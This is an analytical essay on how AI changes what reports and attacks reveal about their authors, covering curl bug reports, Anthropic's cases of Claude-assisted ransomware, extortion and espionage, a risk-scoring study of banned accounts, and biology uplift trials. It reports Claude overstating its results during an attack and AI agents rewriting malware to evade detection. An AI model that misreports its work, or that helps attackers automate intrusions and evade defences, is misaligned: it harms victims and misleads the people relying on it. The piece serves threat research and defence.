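In 2025, people could no longer judge whether a bug report to curl was sound by how polished it was. By 2026 most reports were sound again, but a sound report was no longer evidence that the reporter was skilled.

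The evidence for the second change is indirect, because nobody has tested what curl's reporters can do without AI. Stenberg writes that anyone with time and some willingness to experiment can now find security problems. The project also gets detailed duplicate reports, apparently because several people ran the same tools on the same code. He suspects that some people who submit code changes don't understand what their AI agent has produced. The 45 findings in November arrived in an automated email, so there was no individual reporter whose skill could be judged.

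This second change does less harm to a bounty programme than to an employer, because the programme pays for the flaw rather than the finder's ability. If a beginner with a chatbot finds a real vulnerability in curl, the fix protects users just as well as if an expert had found it. But a confirmed vulnerability in curl was also something researchers could be proud of, and an employer who sees one on a résumé now has much less reason than before to take it as a sign of skill.

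A reporter who understands the flaw can answer questions, judge how serious it is and help with the fix. The project loses that help when reporters don't understand their own reports, and someone who pastes each question into a chatbot only slows the conversation down. curl now asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words. A chatbot can write a brief explanation too, so the rule will probably save reading time but reveal little about who understands the flaw.

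When flaws are easier to find, there is also less reason to pay people for finding them at all. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026. It had spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne attributed the pause to AI changing the balance between finding and fixing. A project like curl would now probably benefit more from funding for maintainers than from funding for more reports.

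### Was curl unusual?

In 2025, reports to curl rose sharply, while other open-source projects with bounties on HackerOne, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, received about the same number as before or slightly fewer. Stenberg suspects that money attracted the bad reports, but these other projects paid too, so money alone cannot explain why curl got so many more. He says he does not know the exact reason.

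The other projects soon had the same problem. Log4j, a widely used tool that records what Java programs do, received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, 3 of which led to published vulnerabilities, and then 50 in the next three months. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, the maintainer ppkarwasz estimates that perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate problem. He planned to spend at most 20% of his Log4j time on such reports and to let the questionable ones wait for weeks or months.

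This limit protects his time, but it brings back the problem of judging reports at a glance. A maintainer who decides within a minute whether a report is "serious" has to rely on its appearance, which AI can easily improve. A real flaw described in a clumsy report may then wait for months while attackers use the same tools to look for it.

The Apache Software Foundation, to which Log4j belongs, also stopped accepting reports through the bounty website huntr.com. Apache's *huntr.com discontinued* says that most of the reports it received by then involved AI, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy. This suggests that a report's source can still be informative even when most reports involve AI.

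### Entry fees, reputation scores and working proofs

An entry fee could discourage people from submitting whatever a chatbot tells them. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw and charges a $50 fee per report, which it refunds if the report is right. A careful reporter who is right half the time gains an average of 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 50 = $225 per report. A careless one who is right 2% of the time loses an average of $39, since 0.02 × 500 − 0.98 × 50 = −39. Without the fee, the careless reporter would gain an average of $10 per report, enough to make a minute of typing worthwhile.

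The fee works like one of Spence's costly signals because it costs less for people who are usually right. If a better AI tool makes the careless reporter right 15% of the time, that person gains 0.15 × 500 − 0.85 × 50 = $32.50 per report on average and starts submitting again. The fee then no longer keeps out unskilled people, but the project does receive some reports of real flaws.

A fee would do more harm at curl now that the project no longer pays for reports. A careful reporter would lose an average of $25 per report, and many people who now report flaws for free would stop. Stenberg also objects that handling payments from many countries, refunds and complaints would create more work for the maintainers, and that some people with real findings could not or would not pay.

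Reputation scores cost reporters nothing, but reporters can escape a bad score by opening a new account if new accounts can submit. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* addresses this by requiring a minimum score based on a researcher's record. Since February 2026, researchers without a score have had to contact the security team over the chat service Slack instead. This should keep out most throwaway accounts, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, like freelancers without reviews on Freelancer.com. A good score also doesn't guarantee a valid report, as the false buffer overflow report of 2023 showed. It may still help, because someone who checked AI's output last year will probably check it this year, however skilled they are without AI.

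Requiring a working proof would have been the best defence against the reports of 2025. The HTTP/3 report came with code that supposedly crashed curl, and anyone who ran it would have found that it did not. Ideally a computer runs the code before a person reads the report. curl already does something similar with proposed code changes, which have to pass about 200 automatic checks before a maintainer spends time on them. In January 2026 false vulnerability reports were overwhelming curl, but bad AI code changes were not yet a problem.

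Proofs are much less useful for screening the reports of late 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that producing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two". A proof can also show that something goes wrong without showing that it endangers anyone. The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with code to reproduce them, but the maintainers still had to work out that 36 were ordinary bugs.

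## Three cyberattacks and what they showed about their operators

curl's maintainers can at least ask a reporter to explain a flaw. Analysts who investigate a cyberattack rarely get to question the attacker. They work from what the intruder leaves behind, such as malicious software (malware), messages to the victim and records of when the intruder was active. From these traces they estimate how skilled the attackers are, how many people and how much money they have, and sometimes who they are.

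### How analysts judge an attacker

The quality of the malware suggests skill, because programs that work reliably and avoid detection used to take years of training to write. A wide range of techniques suggests a team, because few people are expert in all of databases, phones, office networks and web applications. Analysts often describe this range with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts cyberattack techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data.

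Language and coding style can point to particular people. Odd grammar in a ransom note or the comments in a program's code may reveal the writer's native language. Programmers also have habits in how they name things, which old code they reuse and which mistakes they repeat. If the same habits appear in two attacks, the same person may have written both programs.

These clues were never proof, because attackers could buy good malware or plant a few words of a foreign language. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes the "script kiddies", who ran other people's hacking tools without understanding them. Even so, investigators for decades took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report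 finds*.

Suppose that states are behind 10 of every 100 attacks, and that 60% of state attacks use advanced malware but only 2% of the rest do. Advanced malware then turns up in 6 state attacks and 1.8 others, so an analyst who finds it can be 77% sure that a state is responsible. If AI raises the share among the other attackers from 2% to 30%, 27 of their attacks use advanced malware, and the analyst's confidence should fall to 18%. If state groups meanwhile turn to ordinary tools, until only 30% of their attacks use advanced malware, finding it no longer helps the analyst, because the chance that a state is responsible is 10% with or without it.

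AI companies can see what an attacker asked their models to do, and outside analysts cannot. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which the attack as it looked from outside can be compared with how the operator used Claude.

### The ransomware seller

In the report that covered the North Korean IT workers, Anthropic also described a UK-based ransomware seller it calls GTG-5004. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so an attacker can demand money to restore them. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, charging $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for a full kit with a web console, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from security software.

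An outside analyst examining the kit would probably have taken the seller for an experienced malware developer. The ransomware had features meant to evade security products, and later versions were more advanced, as if the author were improving. Writing such a program used to require knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals.

Anthropic saw from the account that the seller relied almost completely on Claude and apparently could not write the encryption or fix faults without it. The later versions were better because the seller kept telling Claude what to do next.

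This is much better evidence of low skill than anything in the malware, but as with the North Korean workers, it is indirect. The seller's trouble with fixing faults is the strongest evidence, since a competent programmer would eventually step in when Claude got stuck. However, Anthropic says only that the seller "does not appear capable" of the work. It shows the seller's forum advertisements but not the requests to Claude, so outsiders cannot judge how basic those requests were. It also does not say how many buyers or victims there were.

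Another case in the same report shows that heavy use of AI does not prove a lack of skill. A Russian-speaking developer also relied on Claude to write most of a malicious program, but Anthropic judged that this person knew Windows well. Presumably the developer's instructions revealed that knowledge. Samples of the program appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code. An analyst who downloaded one would have had the program but not the instructions, and might have rated the developer as no more skilled than GTG-5004.

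### Seventeen victims and one operator

In the second case, GTG-2002, the attacker stole data from at least 17 organisations within about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the data, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The ransom notes cited each victim's finances and the regulations it might have broken.

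Anthropic attributes the whole operation to a single cybercriminal using Claude Code, a version of Claude that runs commands on a computer by itself. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. From outside, the operation would have looked like the work of a gang, because it involved breaking in, reading the accounts and writing the threats. If one victim took one person two weeks by hand, 17 victims in a month would keep about eight people busy.

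The logs are good evidence of the group's size but reveal little about the operator's skill without AI. Anthropic says that such attacks would be harder and slower for an individual to carry out by hand, which is also true for an expert, but it does not say that this person was unable to hack without AI. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and ranked targets by priority, and someone who can write such a file knows a good deal about break-ins.

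But the operator may not have written the instruction file. Such files are easy to copy, and a chatbot can draft one. ITPro reports a later case in which an attacker also relied on ready-made instructions of this kind. An impressive file is therefore weak evidence of the operator's skill.

The language of the ransom notes would not have helped an analyst much either, because the English was Claude's. Anthropic's reconstruction of the instruction file includes a request to communicate in Russian, while its reconstructed notes to victims are in English.

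### A state group with ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators, GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

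An analyst could easily have made the opposite mistake here. The group used mostly free, widely available security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. Investigators at a single victim might have seen only tools that an ordinary criminal could have downloaded. Only the pace was unusual. It reached several operations per second at times, which is a sign of automation but not of a government.

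Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people supplied about 3–5% of the working time here. That is less than the 10–20% estimated for the whole campaign, perhaps because choosing targets and starting each operation took more of their attention.

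People who do a small share of the work can still be skilled. Claude often exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Someone had to check these claims, which probably required knowledge of the subject. The group had also built its own scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out many steps by itself), and apparently passed its access to other teams after the first stage.

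All this suggests a capable organisation, but Anthropic did not observe its members working without AI. If the attribution to China is correct, they were probably well trained, though that conclusion is based on who they are rather than what they did. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic did not explain what pointed to China and published no technical traces that other researchers could compare with their own.

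The group's scaffolding would be weaker evidence today. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that anyone can now download software that does much of the same job, and that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

### Does AI-written code hide its author?

If state groups and petty criminals use the same model, their code may look the same. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives three reasons to expect that attacks will become harder to attribute. AI makes different people's code more alike, removes telltale language from phishing emails and other texts, and makes the timing of operations less regular. Anthropic made the first point after studying GTG-5004.

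These arguments are plausible, but neither organisation measured how often attribution fails. A direct test would have programmers whose earlier code is available write new programs, some with AI and some without. Analysts or software would then try to match each program to its author. The results would probably depend on how much people edit the model's code, because someone who rewrites half of it leaves more of their own habits in it than someone who accepts it all.

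AI can also make unrelated attackers look connected. CSIS mentions two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws because both contain code from WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Before AI, an analyst who found the same unusual mistakes in two programs had good reason to suspect a common author, but now the mistakes may come from a chatbot that two unrelated authors used.

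Some clues about the operators survive even when AI does the work. In November 2026, Google reported on attackers who had automated an entire operation with AI. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that Google identified them as Russian speakers from comments in the code, including instructions for the user on where to enter access keys. This is modest evidence, because many people outside Russia speak Russian and a model will write comments in any language on request. Google did not name a group or a state.

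The choice of victims can reveal more about an operator, because spies and thieves still have different goals when they use AI. Anthropic linked one operator to Russian state espionage partly because the targets were Ukrainian officials, European defence bodies and makers of military drones. The group's code would have been a poor guide, because AI agents rewrote the malware whenever a security product recognised it, until the product no longer did. Analysts therefore could not rely on seeing the same program twice.

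Carelessness can also reveal an operator's skill. A French-speaking criminal in the same report ran an efficient automated search through 1.8 million phone apps for leaked passwords and keys, but made the basic mistake of leaving the address of one of their own servers exposed. An analyst who looked only at the software would have missed that mistake.

Anthropic identified these operators, but it could read their requests to Claude. An analyst without those logs might not have been able to identify them.

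### How much do unskilled attackers gain?

CSIS doubts that AI has transformed cybercrime and argues that state groups have mostly used it to refine abilities they already had. The Russian group Fancy Bear, for example, built AI into a piece of malware, but the security company CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication.

CSIS also doubts that beginners gain much from AI. For as little as $300, criminals can subscribe to a chatbot that writes malicious code, but the code often contains serious errors, and people with little skill may not notice them. On this view, the people who gain most have moderate skill. They know enough to check AI's output but used to lack the staff for large operations.

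A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 fits this account well. CSIS says that a single capable operator directed every stage but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to achieve far more than they could have alone. GTG-2002 may have been a similar case. GTG-5004 fits less well, unless the seller knew more than Anthropic thought.

Overall attack statistics do not show who benefits from AI. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but that number would have risen even if the same attackers had only started using chatbots to write their emails.

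SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes an attacker who planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. Google's researchers said in September 2026 that AI lets such attackers work at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups.

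But CSIS expected AI to provide scale and speed. An attacker with few resources may also still be skilled, and Google's account does not establish what this one could have done without AI. Google's examples of state groups partly support CSIS too, because several groups used AI to research targets, translate messages or write malware, which they could presumably do before.

The newer cases in Anthropic's report of September 2026 are harder to fit into the sceptical account. CyberScoop highlights a lone activist who targeted European political parties, and an operation run at least partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university. The university operation found more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in one month.

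The word "possible" matters because most of what Anthropic's scanner sent to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs. Being an undergraduate is also weak evidence of low skill. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how often people with little training succeed.

CSIS's claims about automation have held up worst. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and said that AI was not producing zero-day exploits at scale. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first known attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. One exploit does not amount to production at scale, and Google may have stopped the attack. But by November, Google had found the Russian-speaking attackers whose system discovered flaws and broke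 into websites without a person involved at any stage of the intrusion.

When AI runs the whole intrusion, the quality of the attack reveals very little about the person who started it. Building the system may have taken considerable skill, but a later user might need only a copy. Google expects attackers to keep using such systems because they are easy to start using and to extend.

Even so, beginners may fail often. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. CSIS would predict this of people who cannot check a model's output. Defenders still have to deal with the few exploits that work, whether or not the people who published them understand why.

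## The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic scored for risk

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers better evidence than a few notable cases on whether skill and danger usually go together among people who misuse AI. The three Anthropic researchers examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They conclude that what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how the attackers get AI to carry out a whole operation.

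Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study covers only those with enough detail about the misuse to classify it. For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, picked out the techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

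That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because the two numbers are so close, each observation probably means that an account used a particular technique at least once, not that it used it a single time.

### How the risk score works

The researchers also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

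Threat is worth up to 35 points and covers how clearly the person intended harm, how technically sophisticated they seemed, what they did to avoid detection and whether other intelligence pointed to a known attacker. Vulnerability is also worth up to 35 points and covers how much the model could help with the harm and how risky the interface was, not software bugs. Agentic tools like Claude Code, and connections that let a program send requests to the model, get the most points because they can automate an attack. Impact is worth up to 30 points and covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and by Anthropic's safety classifiers (software that flags harmful requests).

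Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a zero in one part does not hide the other two. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with an agentic coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that could spread from computer to computer. The user means no harm, so a multiplied score would be zero, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had produced the exploit. In the second example, someone with obvious criminal intent has built working malware but has no known victim yet.

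The table shows the difference with made-up points. To get the last column, we divide each part by its maximum, multiply the three fractions and scale the result to 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Criminal with malware but no victim | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Middling on everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9 |

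The first and third accounts both score 45 in total, although they have little in common. The total can help investigators decide which accounts to look at first, but they have to look at the parts of the score to learn why an account is worrying.

Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score includes potential consequences, so it doesn't measure only the damage done. It also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

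### Weak links with skill and number of techniques

The study compares the score with several things that analysts have used to judge attackers.

| Signal | Relationship with risk |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score |
| Number of different techniques | Correlation of 0.27 with the score |
| Interface (chat, Claude Code or a direct connection) | No statistically detectable difference |
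| Using AI to move through a victim's network | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

For the first row, the researchers removed the sophistication grade from the total, because the grade would otherwise have correlated partly with itself. A correlation of 0.28 means sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² = 0.078).

This correlation is weak, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.34 across the 832 accounts. If both quantities follow bell curves, the more sophisticated of two accounts also scores higher on everything else 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

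The number of techniques an actor used was also a poor guide to skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature, well-resourced operation.

Some of this breadth may come from how Anthropic counts techniques. If someone asks Claude for a program that steals files from a computer, disguises its own code and switches off the antivirus software, that one request could count as malware development, data collection, obfuscation and impairing defences. Each of these four appears in more than half of the accounts. The count also includes techniques that people only asked Claude to write code for, whereas analysts who investigate a break-in count what the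 intruder actually did. Someone whose chat log shows sixteen techniques may therefore have achieved much less than an intruder who used sixteen in a victim's network.

The study also has no logs from attackers who worked without AI, so it can show that sophistication and breadth are weak signals now, but not that they used to be better ones. Galdin and Silbert could make a before-and-after comparison because they had cover letters from before and after ChatGPT.

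### How Claude graded sophistication

Claude graded each actor's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. It considered the expertise the activity required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made or off the shelf, and the depth of the capabilities. Of these, only the operator's skill is directly about the person, since Claude may have supplied the expertise or built the custom tool.

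The grade therefore mixes unaided skill with assisted performance. Prompts are better evidence of skill than finished malware, but the operator may have copied them, as may have happened with GTG-2002's instruction file. Guru and colleagues do not report testing Claude's grades on people whose unaided skill was known.

Errors in the grades could have raised or lowered the correlation. Random errors would lower it, so if the grades correlated at 0.7 with actual skill, skill itself would correlate at 0.28/0.7 = 0.40 with the rest of the score. But Claude's help may have made some accounts look both more sophisticated and more dangerous, in which case the correlation between unaided skill and the rest of the score could be below 0.28.

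The rest of the score also includes points for impact and for the model's contribution, which may relate to skill in opposite ways. Experts can probably do more damage than beginners but need less help from AI. If so, they would get more points for impact and fewer for the model's contribution, and the two differences would partly cancel out. A correlation of 0.28 with the total is therefore compatible with a strong link between skill and damage.

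### Which accounts are missing

Anthropic could only study people it had caught, and this can distort a correlation. Suppose that among all malicious accounts, sophistication correlates at 0.66 with the other signs of danger. If Anthropic catches only the half with the highest combined score on the two measures, the correlation among those accounts falls to 0.28, because an account that scores low on one measure gets caught only if it scores high enough on the other.

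Selection can also exaggerate a correlation. If automated filters caught many trivial accounts and investigators traced a few serious, skilled operations, the sample would contain too few cases in between. We don't know enough about how accounts entered the study to tell which effect was larger.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic can observe only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other companies' models or open-source ones to avoid monitoring. The data would then understate what the most capable attackers do. A sample with few experts would also tend to have a weaker correlation between skill and risk because its range of skill is narrower, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players.

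### What the rank correlation of 0.96 shows

Guru and colleagues also ranked all 832 accounts with and without the sophistication grade. The two rankings correlated at 0.96, and the top six accounts were in the same order in both. This is good evidence that Claude's opinion of people's skill did not decide which accounts ranked highest.

It is poor evidence that skill matters little, because removing a small part of a total rarely changes the ranking much. Suppose the sophistication grades varied a third as much as the rest of the score. This table shows how strongly the totals with and without the grade would then correlate:

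| Correlation of sophistication with the rest of the score | Correlation of the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 |

The result would be close to 0.96 whether skill was unrelated or strongly related to the rest of the score. Removing the grade also doesn't remove skill's effect on the other parts of the score, for example where skill helped someone avoid detection or reach more victims.

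### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used eleven months of Anthropic's data, fewer than 1% of the accounts were at high or critical risk. The increase was therefore mostly in medium-risk accounts.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better models could also have raised the scores, because part of the score depends on how much the model can help. The same person making the same request might get more points in early 2026 than in spring 2025. A shift from chat to Claude Code would have had a similar effect. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an average increase of only about 6 points would produce the whole rise.

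The researchers favor the explanation that people with low or moderate skill increasingly used AI during live attacks as well as for preparation. As evidence, they cite that account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a victim's system) became 8.9% more common, while phishing, which attackers often use to get in, became 8.6% less common.

These changes fit the explanation, but they are small compared with a 1.7-fold increase in the share of riskier accounts. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year. Guru and colleagues also say the later stages of an attack remained a small part of the activity. Much of the rise probably came from something other than the choice of techniques.

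### AI inside the victim's network

Attackers who break into one computer often use it to reach others in the same network, which security analysts call lateral movement. Of the 832 accounts, 54 (6.5%) used AI for this, compared with 560 that used AI to develop malware. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, which made lateral movement the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques.

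This makes sense, because someone moving through a network already has a victim, while malware may never leave its author's computer. But the link may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. If that weight feeds into an account's score, some of the ten-point difference comes from the scoring method itself.

Lateral movement is also too rare to help much in ranking the whole sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the 54 accounts and the others amounts to a correlation of about 0.26, no higher than the correlations for sophistication or the number of techniques. An investigator should take those 54 accounts seriously, but the marker doesn't distinguish among the other 778. Some of those people might also have reached lateral movement if Anthropic had not banned them first.

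### Does scaffolding separate the most dangerous attackers?

GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, had the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques, so the number of techniques cannot explain the group's score.

Guru and colleagues attribute this to the group's scaffolding, which let Claude run security tools by itself, find login details on one system and use them to enter the next without waiting for instructions. Anthropic calls scaffolding the "more durable differentiator" between attackers, because using AI inside victims' networks is becoming more common and will soon distinguish fewer of them.

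The mechanism is plausible because a person who has to copy every command out of a chat window can attack only a few targets at once, and scaffolding removes that limit. Since 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, having an agentic tool was clearly not enough to stand out, and what they built around it might matter more.

However, the study does not report how much scaffolding each of the 832 accounts had or how closely scaffolding correlated with risk. The detailed evidence comes from GTG-1002, which differed from most of the other accounts in several ways. For example, it had penetrated government targets, which presumably earned it points for impact.

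GTG-1002 is also a bad example of danger without skill. Its score of 100 required full marks on all three parts, so Claude presumably gave the group its top grade for technical sophistication. The case shows that a dangerous group can have an ordinary list of techniques, but it doesn't show that an unskilled group could have done what GTG-1002 did.

Unskilled attackers may not need to build scaffolding themselves. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of attackers using ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks. These were made for penetration testing, in which companies have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses. That month, Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next year.

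Downloaded scaffolding can do as much harm as scaffolding an attacker wrote, so its use may still be a useful sign of danger. But if most attackers come to use downloaded frameworks, scaffolding will no longer distinguish the more dangerous ones, just as Anthropic expects of the techniques used inside networks. The quality of the scaffolding might still differ, but analysts would need a way to measure it.

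Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked intrusions in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Outside analysts may be able to use such traces to tell when an agent is at work, but not necessarily whether the operator built it.

### Verizon's analysis

Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. For the 2026 edition, Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 actors from March 2025 to February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with as many as 40 or 50.

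Verizon wanted to know whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, lists known malicious programs and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses. For every technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many of these programs already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one listed program.

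Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a technique can be familiar to defenders and still be too hard for a beginner. AI could therefore make many more people dangerous without introducing any new techniques. Verizon says that AI lowers the barrier for less sophisticated attackers, but its test cannot show how many people can now carry out attacks that were previously beyond them, because it measures how common a technique is, not how hard it is to carry out.

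Verizon also compared what people asked Claude for with how real breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a victim's systems, but the share of breaches in Verizon's own records that began with phishing had barely changed for several years. AI may have improved the emails without fooling many more employees.

Exploiting software vulnerabilities made up another 32% of the AI-assisted methods. The share of real breaches that began this way rose from 20% to 31% in a year. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the median time organisations took to fully fix a critical vulnerability also increased, from 32 to 43 days.

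This comparison is valuable because it uses data from victims, which ARiES mostly lacks. But Verizon took the accounts and their risk ratings from Anthropic, so its analysis is not an independent replication. OpenAI or Google could attempt one with accounts they have banned. Ideally, they would have human experts grade people's skill separately from the tools AI built for them, then check whether skill predicted the number of victims.

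### Changes to MITRE ATT&CK

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues argue that the catalogue does not cover what made GTG-1002 dangerous. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. Anthropic says it is discussing with MITRE how to include such behaviour.

MITRE's record of the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists the group's actions under existing techniques. Under account discovery, for example, a comment says that the group used Claude Code to search a database for accounts with high privileges. An analyst who only counts techniques would miss that AI did the work, because the same technique would be listed if a person had typed the commands.

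The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which came out before Anthropic's study, expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI. According to the security company SCYTHE, that version of ATT&CK included techniques called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services". It also split defence evasion, a tactic that 84.4% of the accounts in the study had used, into two tactics. Anyone who repeats the study with the new version will therefore get different tactic counts even if attackers behave as before.

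The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It does not list Anthropic as a contributor, so it is unclear how much the study influenced these additions. An entry that only records the use of AI will soon apply to most attackers. To test the claim about scaffolding, analysts would need to record how much of each attack the AI ran on its own.

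## Two trials of AI help for novices in biology

Anthropic's logs record what the holders of 832 banned accounts did with Claude, but nobody knows what those people could have done without it. An uplift trial can answer that kind of question by giving AI to one group and withholding it from another. In February 2026, researchers published two such trials on biology that someone could misuse, one in a laboratory and one at a computer. Participants in both used largely the same AI models, from mid-2025. AI made no detectable difference to the main result in the laboratory but a very large difference at the computer.

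### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions.

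Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet, on devices that blocked all known AI tools. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well the safeguards worked.

Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Participants learned the goal of each task and had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to ask for. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

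| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. Growing cells was the only task where the difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. But people may drop out for different reasons in the two groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everybody.

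AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who gets far in a task is counted at every step along the way. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this and still gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

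### What nine completions can rule out

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, far more than actually did. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. With only 5 finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's test.

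If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to 17.4%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

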